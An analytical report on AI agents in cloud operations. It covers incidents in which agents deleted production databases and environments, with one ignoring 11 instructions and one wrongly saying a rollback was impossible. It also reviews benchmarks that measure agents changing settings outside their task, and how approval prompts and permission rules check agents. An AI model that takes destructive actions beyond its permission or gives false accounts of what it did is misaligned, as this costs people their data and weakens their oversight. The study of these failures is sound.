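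Crane's post drew attention partly because of the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's agent similarly told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking". These statements are poor evidence of what caused the deletions.

A language model asked why it ran a destructive command generates its answer from the conversation so far, which by then includes the command, the damage and the customer's upset messages. It does not look up a record of the calculation that led to the command. Its answer may be correct, but a plausible invention would read the same. For this reason, The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with skepticism.

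In its confession, the PocketOS agent admitted to breaking a broader rule than the one it quoted. The quoted rule forbade destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, though the rule's author would surely have objected to that too. Crane treated the confession as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules, but the quoted text equally supports the conclusion that the written rules did not cover this kind of deletion.

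More importantly, Replit's agent was wrong that a rollback was impossible. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

What an agent writes before it acts is more useful. Claude's remark that "destroy" would be cleaner came before the deletion and was part of the text from which the model produced its next step. The remark may not reveal everything that influenced the choice, but it shows what Grigorev could have known in time to stop the command, which matters in judging how much of the blame is his.

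### How the parties divide the blame

Grigorev blames himself, writing that he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He said in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so he could hardly claim not to know the tool. But his verdict is generous to Claude, because the agent put into use an old state file that he had supplied for comparison. That step contributed to the outage whether or not he should have been watching.

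Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says little about PocketOS's own part. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, objected that PocketOS had kept a powerful token among its code. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway. Both were real weaknesses, but Crane has a fair answer to the first, since Railway concedes that its process did not make the token's powers clear.

Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. A reader could reasonably take this as a promise of more than a written instruction to the model. Crane argues that such instructions are only advice and that the barrier has to be in the systems that receive the commands. Replit's agent ignored 11 instructions from Lemkin, which supports Crane's argument. Replit accepted responsibility more readily than the companies around PocketOS,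 perhaps because it sold both the agent and the hosting and could not blame another company.

Crane left the model developer's share for a later post. Anthropic's general response has been to have software check its agent's commands. @IT reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that Anthropic then tested 1,053 people by replacing one prompt in a session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the commands that misled Grigorev and Alone_Ad_3375 did not look plainly dangerous. Even so, if six in seven people approve a command they should refuse, an agent vendor cannot shift all the blame to the customer by showing that a prompt appeared.

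Railway's defence is that its system carried out any instruction that came with a valid token, as it always had. AWS's system did the same in Grigorev's case. A hosting company cannot know what a customer intends, and programs that delete thousands of temporary test systems a day would be useless if a person had to confirm each deletion. But Railway already gave people 48 hours to reverse deletions made on its website, and it had not extended that protection to deletions made by programs.

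Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later took the stricter view that whoever operates an agent is responsible for anything it does. He said this while apologising in a separate dispute, reported by Inc. Russia, after an agent that a Railway employee was testing got out of control on the systems of another hosting company, Primcloud. By that standard, PocketOS would be responsible for the whole deletion, whatever a court might decide about the cost. But although PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully, only Railway could have added the 48-hour delay.

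## Controlled tests of AI agents on cloud operations work

In controlled tests, researchers build a copy of a cloud system, deliberately break it, let an agent try to repair it, and repeat the process many times. They count successful repairs as well as failed ones, which customers' accounts do not.

Two such tests appeared in 2025. Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab installs a small application and injects faults for agents to detect, locate, explain and repair, according to *RIVA* (2026). IBM's ITBench also breaks live applications, but its scoring was easy to satisfy. Clark, Su and colleagues, who built a more demanding test, point out in *SREGym* (2026) that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, a program could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting parts of the application, without fixing the defect.

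### One test from fault to score

SREGym has 90 problems. Its applications run on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, connects and restarts the small services that make up a large app.

In one problem, the test software installs a small social network application, sends it traffic from simulated users, and then changes a network port in the settings of the service that looks up users. Other services can no longer reach that service, so users' requests fail.

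The agent has 30 minutes. It can query measurements such as error rates, search the logs, follow a single request from one service to the next, and run Kubernetes commands that inspect or change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, attempts a repair, and submits again when it has finished. The agent is not told whether its diagnosis was right.

A separate language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, which cover the faulty component, the details of the fault and how far its effects reached. Its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. An ordinary program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

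Some runs included "noise", meaning brief, unrelated problems such as a few dropped connections. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when it was noise and they had already seen evidence of the real fault.

Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times. Without noise, the coding agent Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6 per cent of the faults and repaired 75.6 per cent. It did both in only 60.7 per cent of runs, because some repairs worked despite a wrong diagnosis. For example, restarting a service can clear a fault the agent has misunderstood. With noise, correct diagnoses fell to 62.6 per cent, while the repair rate hardly changed.

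### Scores on newer and harder tests

The newest models do better than their predecessors, but they still fail often. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 repair tasks, for a total of 3,000 trials. After the agent declares the repair complete, the test keeps traffic running for three minutes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has damaged no protected data and changed nothing outside the task. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, passed 37 per cent.

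In more than half of the trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59 per cent of those trials passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still clearing. Others broke what they had just repaired, for instance by setting a database connection limit correctly and then raising it too far. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39 to 44 per cent and more than doubled the average cost.

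In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once. No agent repaired more than 2.4 per cent of them in time. But each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes and the test activated the agent every two minutes, so a human engineer would probably have missed most of them too.

For databases, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DBA-Bench*, tested agents on 106 problems in PostgreSQL, a popular database program.

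| Test | Problems | Models | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, Clark and colleagues | 90 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 38–73% | 40–79% | Three runs per problem |
| DBA-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 106 | Six general models, and two database agents using GPT-5.5 | 33% on average | 20% on average | One run per problem |
| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | About 60 per run | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0–49% | 0–2% | Average over three applications |
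| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | 20 | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Not graded | 26–59% | Three runs at each reasoning setting |

The faults, time limits and scoring differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. They do suggest that an agent's ability to explain a fault is a poor predictor of whether it can repair the fault safely. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), the strongest models named the faulty service in 91 to 99.7 per cent of incidents but proposed a valid recovery in only 37 to 60 per cent.

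These studies reveal less about how much an agent's results vary between attempts. Fu and colleagues warn that three runs leave wide margins of error. Tian and colleagues tried one agent on two further fault schedules for the same application, and it scored 7.3 out of 100 on one and 17.0 on the other. Chance was not the only reason for the gap, since the schedules differed.

A railway manager who sees an agent repair a fault once has learned little about how it will handle the next one. If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of repairing a certain fault on each attempt, then in three attempts it will succeed at least once and fail at least once 72 per cent of the time.

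### How often agents make things worse

A failed repair that changes nothing only wastes time. The dispute over Kiro depends more on how often agents do damage, which few tests measure. Fu and colleagues compared nine tests, including their own, in which agents can make changes. Only two fully check whether a repair damaged something else or went beyond its task. Three check this in part, and the other four have either no such check or none that is reported.

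In Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change in 448 of the 3,000 trials, or 15 per cent. In well over half of those cases, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. Such a change may have no effect on users, so this figure does not measure how often the agent caused outages.

Tian and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. They ran the same schedule of faults with an agent and with nobody doing anything, counted the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and compared the two:

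degradation level = 100 × (bad requests with the agent ÷ bad requests with no action)

If the railway's faults would spoil 2,000 ticket searches when left alone and 3,000 when an agent tries to help, the agent's level is 150. Any level above 100 means users would have been better off without the agent.

With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents had levels above 100, the worst being 150.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, and its level of 100.8 could easily be due to chance. The choice of model can therefore decide whether an agent helps or harms. Harmful repairs are not unique to AI, since a conventional rule-based program with no language model had a level of 111.

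Staying within the task did not guarantee a good result, because an agent can harm users by restarting the service it was supposed to repair. The agent with the worst level took only 1.5 per cent of its actions outside the services affected by the incident it was working on. Another agent using the same model took 22 per cent of its actions outside them, yet its level was 87.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small, freely available models database chores that contained traps, and measured permanent data loss. The chores included freeing disk space and cleaning up a test copy that sat beside production. With the databases' standard settings, 3 to 17 per cent of trials ended in permanent loss, depending on the model. On one database, Valkey, 23 of the 57 losses happened when a command meant for the test copy emptied production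 instead.

In more than half of the trials where data was lost, however, the agent destroyed only a backup copy. In one task, agents were told to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup, so some lost data by doing exactly as instructed. The researchers also develop a database tool of their own. Larger models might do better than those tested.

Vague instructions also lead agents to overstep. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 kinds of task from real incidents and product documentation, and worded each in 32 ways. An instruction might name the exact item to delete, or ask only for the removal of "the old one" when several items fit that description. Agents changed the wrong thing or acted too broadly in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted. Hints that a mistake would affect production made them only slightly less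 likely to act. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the researchers had switched off approval prompts, so these figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes when a careful engineer uses them.

There is also some evidence that agents act cautiously. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a small pilot on network changes in which agents gave up on a task rather than damage neighbouring systems. But the pilot's network kept those systems apart anyway, and some conditions had only four runs.

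These rates depend heavily on which faults and traps the researchers chose, so none can be used to estimate how often Kiro would delete a live environment. They are still evidence against assuming that harmful actions by agents are freak events.

### STRATUS and the undo rule

An agent can limit the damage by reversing a repair that makes matters worse. STRATUS, an operations agent presented in 2025 by a group that included several of SREGym's creators, does this under a rule called "transactional no-regression". A transaction is a group of changes that a program can keep or cancel as a whole, and "no regression" means that the group must not leave the system worse off than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares the rule to a rollback mechanism.

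Suppose 5 per cent of the railway's card payments are failing. An agent guesses that the payment service needs more database connections and raises the limit from 50 to 200. The database slows under the extra load, and failures rise to 20 per cent. Under the undo rule, the agent restores the limit to 50, and failures return to 5 per cent. It then restarts a stuck payment server, and the failures stop. Without the rule, the agent might have restarted the server while the limit was still 200, seen little improvement, and abandoned the correct repair.

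STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5 per cent of the faults when there was no noise, the highest rate in the test, and Clark and colleagues credit this ability to undo and retry. The evidence for the rule is weaker than this result suggests, because Claude Code, using the same model, was only three points behind without noise and led by 76 per cent to 61 with it. The two agents also differ in many other ways. With Kimi K2.5, STRATUS repaired only about 40 per cent of the faults, so the ability to undo mistakes did not make up for a weaker model.

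Undoing a change restores settings but does not reverse what happened in the meantime. If the railway takes 100 payments a minute and the bad setting lasts three minutes, about 45 extra payments fail, and some of those passengers will not come back. An agent also cannot take back a sent email or a leaked password.

Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy exists. Kaya and colleagues tested recovery by running 22 typical mistakes as scripts, without AI, on four common databases. The minimum backups that the databases' makers recommend recovered every protected record. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, restoring the backup did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created. Cassandra by default saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table, and every such loss in the trials with agents was reversible. An undo rule would have helped with the deletion of Cost Explorer's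 environment only if AWS could restore that environment quickly.

The rule also depends on what the agent counts as "worse". If an agent deletes the railway's only backup to free disk space, ticket sales continue and every health check passes. The rule wouldn't trigger an undo until the railway needed the backup.

### Agents compared with database administrators

DBA-Bench is one of the few studies that test people and agents on the same faults, which is the comparison needed to assess the Kiro dispute. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the problems. The best automated system did so for 17.9 per cent, and the automated systems averaged 12.4 per cent.

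This very large gap is a reason not to let agents of that generation handle difficult database repairs unsupervised. Its size may depend on how much time and practice the administrators had. Newer models have probably narrowed it, since GPT-6 Astra outperformed older models in Incident-Arena, but that test had no human participants.

The figures are weaker evidence of who does more damage. Agents restored the database in 19.6 per cent of runs and did so safely in 12.4 per cent. If the difference consists of repairs that broke a safety limit, agents made such repairs in about 7 per cent of runs, and more than a third of their repairs were unsafe. They may also have done harm in some of the runs where the repair failed. The administrators failed to make a safe repair in 6.6 per cent of problems, but some of those failures may have been harmless. Agents therefore probably broke the limits more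 often than people did, but the margin could be small or very large.

### Conditions missing from the tests

Test systems are much simpler and better understood than real ones. The largest application in Incident-Arena has 45 services, and its designers know what each one does. A real railway might have a monthly accounting program, written by an engineer who has since left, that reads from an old database. An agent that deletes the database because no ticket sales depend on it would pass a test that checks only ticket sales, and the accountants would discover the mistake at the end of the month.

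SREGym gives its agents measurements, logs and request records straight from the running system, but no internal wiki. The test therefore could not reproduce Amazon's outage of 2 March, in which an AI tool drew bad advice from an outdated wiki page. Researchers could add a few obsolete instructions to a test and count how many agents follow them.

Access in production also differs from access in benchmarks, and can be too broad or too narrow. The engineer's role in the December outage had far broader permissions than it should have, while other companies give agents too little access to do the job. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that could not see the database's own records of the fault and worked through a read-only connection that a person had to operate. It could test a repair only by releasing it and watching live traffic, so each wrong guess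 took as long as a full release, whereas in a benchmark it takes only another test run.

Tests impose time limits, but nobody loses money during them. In a real outage, the person supervising the agent is also under time pressure and may approve a command after a glance because customers are waiting. But an experienced supervisor might catch a mistake that would have gone through in a test with no human present. Tests of agents working alone can therefore make real repairs look safer or more dangerous than they are.

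## Measurements of human review as AI raises the volume of changes

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. During its 90-day reset, it also required two reviewers for every change to its store's most important systems. These rules help only if reviewers have time to check each change properly, and AI tools increase the number of changes they have to review.

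### A company that doubled its output

Engineers usually submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that they ask colleagues to accept into the shared code. Merging a pull request means accepting it, and reverting it means submitting another one that undoes it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for as much use of AI coding tools as its developers wanted. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

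AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Reviewers still had to handle all the extra changes, whatever the cause.

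The company's total number of pull requests rose even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The table applies the percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310, which makes it easier to see how much reviewing people did.

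| Human attention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these rounded figures, people commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold.

A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they read every line and found nothing to add, or because an AI reviewer had already raised the only problem. But the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month, as we would expect if they had no time left for careful reading.

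Careful review was also slow. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 114 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, not by reviewing each change faster.

This company was unusually favourable to AI, so other firms may see a smaller increase in volume. In code repositories the company started before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. A cloud provider whose control plane is many years old might therefore have fewer extra changes to review, though a bad change could also do it more damage.

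### What a flat revert rate leaves out

Common measures of quality changed little as review became thinner. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. This is evidence against a large increase in obviously broken code, because developers would have had to revert much of it.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence about outages, partly because outages are rare. Suppose one pull request in 5,000 causes a serious outage and developers revert each of those changes. If the risk doubled to two in 5,000, the revert rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. That rise would be very hard to see on a chart, but the company would have twice as many serious outages from the same number of changes.

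Even if the failure rate stays flat, the number of failures can grow with the number of changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times after AI adoption, while all pull requests rose about 1.8 times. Developers therefore had more changes to undo, even though the average change looked no worse.

Developers can also repair a fault with new code instead of reverting the old. To look for such repairs, the researchers checked whether developers who submitted an AI-labelled pull request also submitted a bug fix within the next 14 days. These developers submitted more fixes than usual, but also more new features, so they seemed to be doing more work rather than making more mistakes. The check leaves out repairs by colleagues and faults that take longer to appear, like the one behind the Microsoft 365 outage, which ran for more than three months before anyone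 noticed.

The researchers warn that their measures miss incidents. When an agent deletes an environment with a command, as Kiro did, there may be no pull request to revert, so the outage would not appear in these figures. A revert that corrects a misspelled button label also counts the same as one that ends a worldwide outage.

### A worked example of reviewer overload

The following numbers are invented. The railway's engineers make 1,000 changes a week, of which five (0.5 per cent) are dangerous. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, so one gets through. The engineers then adopt AI tools and make 2.09 times as many changes, and the same proportion are dangerous.

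| Situation | Changes a week | Dangerous changes | Reviewers catch | Dangerous changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 1,000 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| More changes, equally careful review | 2,090 | About 10 | 80% | About 2 |
| More changes, hurried review | 2,090 | About 10 | 60% | About 4 |
| Hurried review by two people | 2,090 | About 10 | 84% | Fewer than 2 |

A drop in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent doubles the share of dangerous changes that reviewers miss, from 20 to 40 per cent. If the number of changes also doubles, four times as many dangerous ones reach customers.

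The last row shows the appeal of Amazon's rule that two people must review each change. If each reviewer misses 40 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 per cent. But the railway would need about 4,200 reviews a week instead of 1,000, and the extra work could make both reviewers rush. Their mistakes are also probably related, since each may relax because the other is checking, or both may rely on the same outdated wiki page.

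The example also assumes that AI does not affect the proportion of changes that are dangerous. If AI tools halved that proportion, the railway could make twice as many changes, review them just as carefully, and still let through only one dangerous change a week. He and colleagues did not measure how many dangerous changes reviewers caught, and they note that researchers have only begun to evaluate the automated reviewers that replaced people.

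### Surveys of AI use and failed releases

The DORA research programme, Google's yearly study of software delivery, gives more direct evidence about failures. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), its latest report, is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with faster software delivery, but also with more "instability".

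The programme measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair, such as a rollback, and the share that are unplanned and made only because of an incident in production. A higher score means more problems per release, so if a team also releases more often, its total number of failures rises faster than its score.

According to Encore (2026), the programme estimated in 2024 that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in stability and a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput, the amount of work delivered. By 2025, AI adoption was linked to higher throughput but still to lower stability.

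The programme gave its 2025 estimates on a standardised scale, which compares an effect with the usual spread of answers, so an effect of 0.1 would mean a tenth of a standard deviation. The scale on the chart of AI's effects on ten outcomes goes up to only 0.2, so the link with instability is modest. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) cites the same survey as showing that instability had risen by almost 10 per cent, which is probably a misreading of the scale.

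These estimates come from what people reported, not from incident logs. They also cannot separate the effect of AI from other differences between teams, since a company in a hurry may both adopt AI heavily and skip tests. About 90 per cent of respondents use AI at work, so the survey mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones. Still, the finding is somewhat more credible because it does not help Google sell its AI tools.

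The survey and the study of 802 developers can both be right. A release may need an urgent repair without ever leading to a revert, and the study covers one company with plenty of money for AI, which is not typical of the thousands of workplaces in the survey.

More failed releases do not necessarily mean worse outages either. The DORA research programme's *Errata for the 2025 DORA Report* suggests that teams with good internal platforms (the shared tools engineers use to build and release software) may take more risks because they can recover quickly and cheaply. For the railway, ten bad releases that each last a minute may matter less than one that stops ticket sales for six hours.

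Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, expects stability to improve after speed, and told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise for speed to improve first. In a later report on the financial returns from AI, covered by @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), the programme described an early period of instability and lower productivity as normal. It said testing and change approval become bottlenecks, and advised companies to expand them in advance.

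*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, is less optimistic. It argues that if nobody has time to check the results, stability will not improve merely because engineers get used to the tools. Citing the programme, it says that only 19 of 219 organisations had rewritten their job definitions to include evaluating AI-generated code, although this had become their top hiring priority. The second-hand figure is weak support, but the argument is reasonable.

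#### Vendors' figures

Several companies that sell software for engineering teams published studies in 2026, but none shows how often AI-assisted changes cause incidents compared with other changes. Lightrun surveyed 200 senior managers responsible for operations and reliability, and claims that unexpected behaviour in AI-suggested code is causing severe incidents. Lightrun sells a remedy for this problem, and managers may remember the incidents that AI contributed to without knowing how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble.

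The claim that reviewers are busier has better support. Harness, another vendor, surveyed 700 engineers and managers in five countries. According to Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity*, 81 per cent said developers spent more time on code review after adopting AI, and 28 per cent reported an increase of more than 30 per cent.

Opsera (2026), which sells tools for automating software delivery, reports that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times longer for review than human-written ones. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, AI-labelled ones waited only about 15 per cent longer for a first human review. Much of Opsera's gap may therefore come from differences in the size, author or type of change. Opsera also reports fewer missed bugs with AI, but 15 to 18 per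 cent more security vulnerabilities per line of code.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Peer review happens before code is released, but an agent that runs commands may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. The software records every answer, so these prompts provide some of the best data on human review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93 per cent, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. If the company measured both the same way, refusals fell from 7 per cent of prompts to 3 per cent.

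A high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive, because most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different design, but people seem to engage more when they consider one substantial proposal instead of fifty small ones.

Users also turn the prompts off more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports from Anthropic's data that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code act without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40 per cent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) interprets this as growing trust, but adds that the tool asked about every action by default at the time. Some people may always have wanted fewer prompts and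 only later found the setting.

Attention may also fade within a single session. In the Anthropic test in which only 13.6 per cent of participants refused a plainly dangerous command, about 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each participant saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the fastest clickers from the start. But a decline would fit what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

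If peer reviewers did no better than these participants, more than four of the railway's five dangerous changes would get through each week. They probably do better, since a colleague reading a change to the railway's payment system has more at stake than a paid tester working on someone else's code. Anthropic published the test in an announcement promoting its automatic check, and it reports that business customers who use the check produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which gives their colleagues more to review. In the same announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

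### Job cuts as a rival explanation

Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their business units were handling more urgent "Sev2" incidents each day because of job cuts (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). Amazon disputes that the cuts caused an increase in outages.

The engineers' statement could be true even if the total number of incidents at Amazon did not rise. Suppose a railway has ten teams that handle 20 urgent incidents a day, or two each. If the railway closes two teams and the number of incidents stays the same, each remaining team handles two and a half. The teams would notice the heavier load, but passengers might not unless repairs became slower. Only company-wide counts would settle the dispute, and Amazon has not released them.

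In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 4 per cent of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs (Fortune, 2025), and in January 2026 it cut another 16,000. Together, the two rounds came to about 30,000 jobs, or nearly 9 per cent of the corporate total. In an open letter published between the two rounds, employees wrote that those who remained were expected to produce more in less time (Fortune, 2025).

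The Kiro outage came after the October cuts, and the store outages came after both rounds. But Amazon's briefing note for the March meeting traced a "trend of incidents" back to the third quarter of 2025, before the October cuts were announced. These two rounds therefore cannot have started the trend, though earlier rounds could have contributed.

The cuts also seem to explain less of reviewers' workload than AI does. If Amazon lost reviewers in proportion to its other corporate staff, those who stayed would have about 10 per cent more to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled even though the number of reviewers was growing. If the two effects combine, with twice as many changes and 10 per cent fewer reviewers, each reviewer has about 2.2 times as much to read.

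Commentators offered the same explanation for the Microsoft 365 outage. In an opinion column, *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going*, Gongloff (2026) wrote that the company had "sacrificed a third" of its employees to AI. His own figures do not support this, because they mostly count buyout offers rather than departures. Microsoft offered buyouts to 7 per cent of its workforce in May 2026, cut 2 per cent in July and offered buyouts to another 27 per cent in October. According to Hindustan Times, employees had until 9 December to answer the October offer, so most of those who received it were probably still at work on 12 November. The same newspaper cites estimates of around 8,000 job losses over the past year. Gongloff concedes that nobody can yet say whether the missing employees would have prevented or shortened the outage.

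Rands in Repose, a blog whose author has run large online services, gives a simpler reason for trouble in November. Engineers make many complicated changes in the two or three weeks before the Black Friday sales to prepare for extra traffic. This might help explain why several services failed close together, but it doesn't explain the defect that Microsoft had installed in July or the outages at Amazon's store in March.

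### Comprehension debt

The knowledge lost in job cuts may matter more than the number of people lost. Rands in Repose argues that layoffs have removed people who knew how a system worked and never wrote it down. If only one engineer understands how a railway's old seat database handles cancelled trains, losing that engineer barely changes the average workload but could turn a twenty-minute repair into a day of investigation.

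"Comprehension debt" is the gap between how a system works and how well the people responsible for it understand it. It can grow for months without causing trouble, until something breaks and engineers have to work out how the system behaves while customers wait. Layoffs increase it by removing people who understand the system, but AI can increase it even when nobody leaves, by producing code faster than anyone learns how it works.

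Code review is one way engineers learn about one another's work, so pull requests without a human reviewer are a plausible source of comprehension debt. If nobody reviews a handwritten change, the engineer who wrote it has at least thought it through, but an engineer who accepts an agent's work after a quick look may understand it no better than the rest of the team.

Much of the public case for comprehension debt is opinion. Hindustan Times quotes several technology executives who believe that AI is generating code faster than people can understand it, and the newspaper gives the Microsoft 365 outage as an example. Microsoft announced early on that it had fully restored the service, when it had not. This may show that its engineers misunderstood the failure, but an incomplete measurement or a hasty press officer could have led to the same announcement. One of the executives, Govind Rammurthy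 of the security company eScan, says that the outage illustrates the gap in understanding "whatever its cause", but if any cause would fit, the outage is not evidence that this gap caused it.

Slow repairs predate AI coding agents. In 2012, AWS engineers needed hours to trace a load-balancer outage to deleted data. To attribute a slow repair to comprehension debt, we would need to know that engineers lacked knowledge they would otherwise have had, and that this delayed them.

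He and colleagues cite work by Martin-Lopez and others as evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of code and their sense of ownership. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others, in which developers modified code that others had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. Both results can be true, because clear code can be easy to modify without time pressure even if nobody on the team remembers why it exists. But neither result shows how quickly engineers can repair such code during an outage.

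The DORA research programme measures how long a team takes to recover from a failed release, but counts this as part of throughput, along with how often the team releases software and how quickly a change reaches production. A team could therefore release code much faster, take longer to recover from failed releases, and still get a better throughput score.

A company could test for comprehension debt more directly with a repair drill. The railway might plant similar faults in a test copy of its app, some in code that colleagues had reviewed closely and others in agent-written code that nobody had reviewed. It would then time how long engineers took to find each one. If the faults in the unreviewed code took much longer to find, the railway would know before an outage which code its engineers understood poorly.

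## What permissions and approval rules can stop

Permission rules still apply when reviewers are short of time and miss dangerous changes. AWS's documentation explains how its rules determine which commands are allowed. Other safeguards address some of the mistakes that permissions cannot stop.

### How AWS decides whether to allow an action

Every command to AWS is a request that specifies the sender, the action, and the resource. AWS checks the sender's identity, then collects the policies that apply, which are documents listing permitted or forbidden actions.

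By default, AWS denies anything that no policy explicitly allows, as AWS Community's *Comprehensive Guide of AWS IAM Policy evaluation logic* explains. The exception is the account's root user, who has full access, according to xinghua24's *AWS Policy Evaluation Logic*.

A role starts with no permissions, and the policies attached to it add them. Some resources, such as file stores, have their own policies that can add more. Other policies only set limits. A permissions boundary limits what one role or user can do, an organisation's policies can limit all the accounts it owns, and a session policy limits a single temporary session. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as an intersection, meaning that an action must fall within every limit that applies. An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides every permission.

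For most requests within one account, the rule is roughly:

allowed actions = (actions the role or resource permits) ∩ (each ceiling in use) − (explicit denials)

The formula has an exception when a resource's own policy gives permission directly to a particular session. AWS then allows the action even if the boundary or session policy omits it. An explicit denial would still block the action, so a company that never wants anyone to delete a certain database should explicitly deny deletion rather than rely on a boundary that merely omits it.

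### One deletion under three sets of permissions

Suppose an engineer at the railway has to repair the ticket app. The engineer's role can read error logs, restart servers and delete environments. The engineer starts an agent in a session with that role. If the agent sends a command to delete the production environment, AWS receives a request from the engineer's role, finds a policy that allows it, and deletes the environment, just as it would if the engineer had chosen the action instead of a language model.

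Now suppose that the railway gives the agent a role of its own, which can read logs and restart servers.

| Check on the deletion | Agent in the engineer's role | Agent in its own role | Agent's own role, widened by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a policy explicitly deny it? | No | No | No |
| Does the role permit it? | Yes | No: refused here | Yes |
| Does the boundary permit it? | No boundary set | No boundary set | No: refused here |
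| Result | Environment deleted | Environment survives | Environment survives |

In the middle case, AWS blocks the deletion because no policy allows it. In the last column, somebody has mistakenly added deletion to the agent's role, but the boundary still excludes it. Amazon described a similar mistake, in which a role had "broader permissions than expected".

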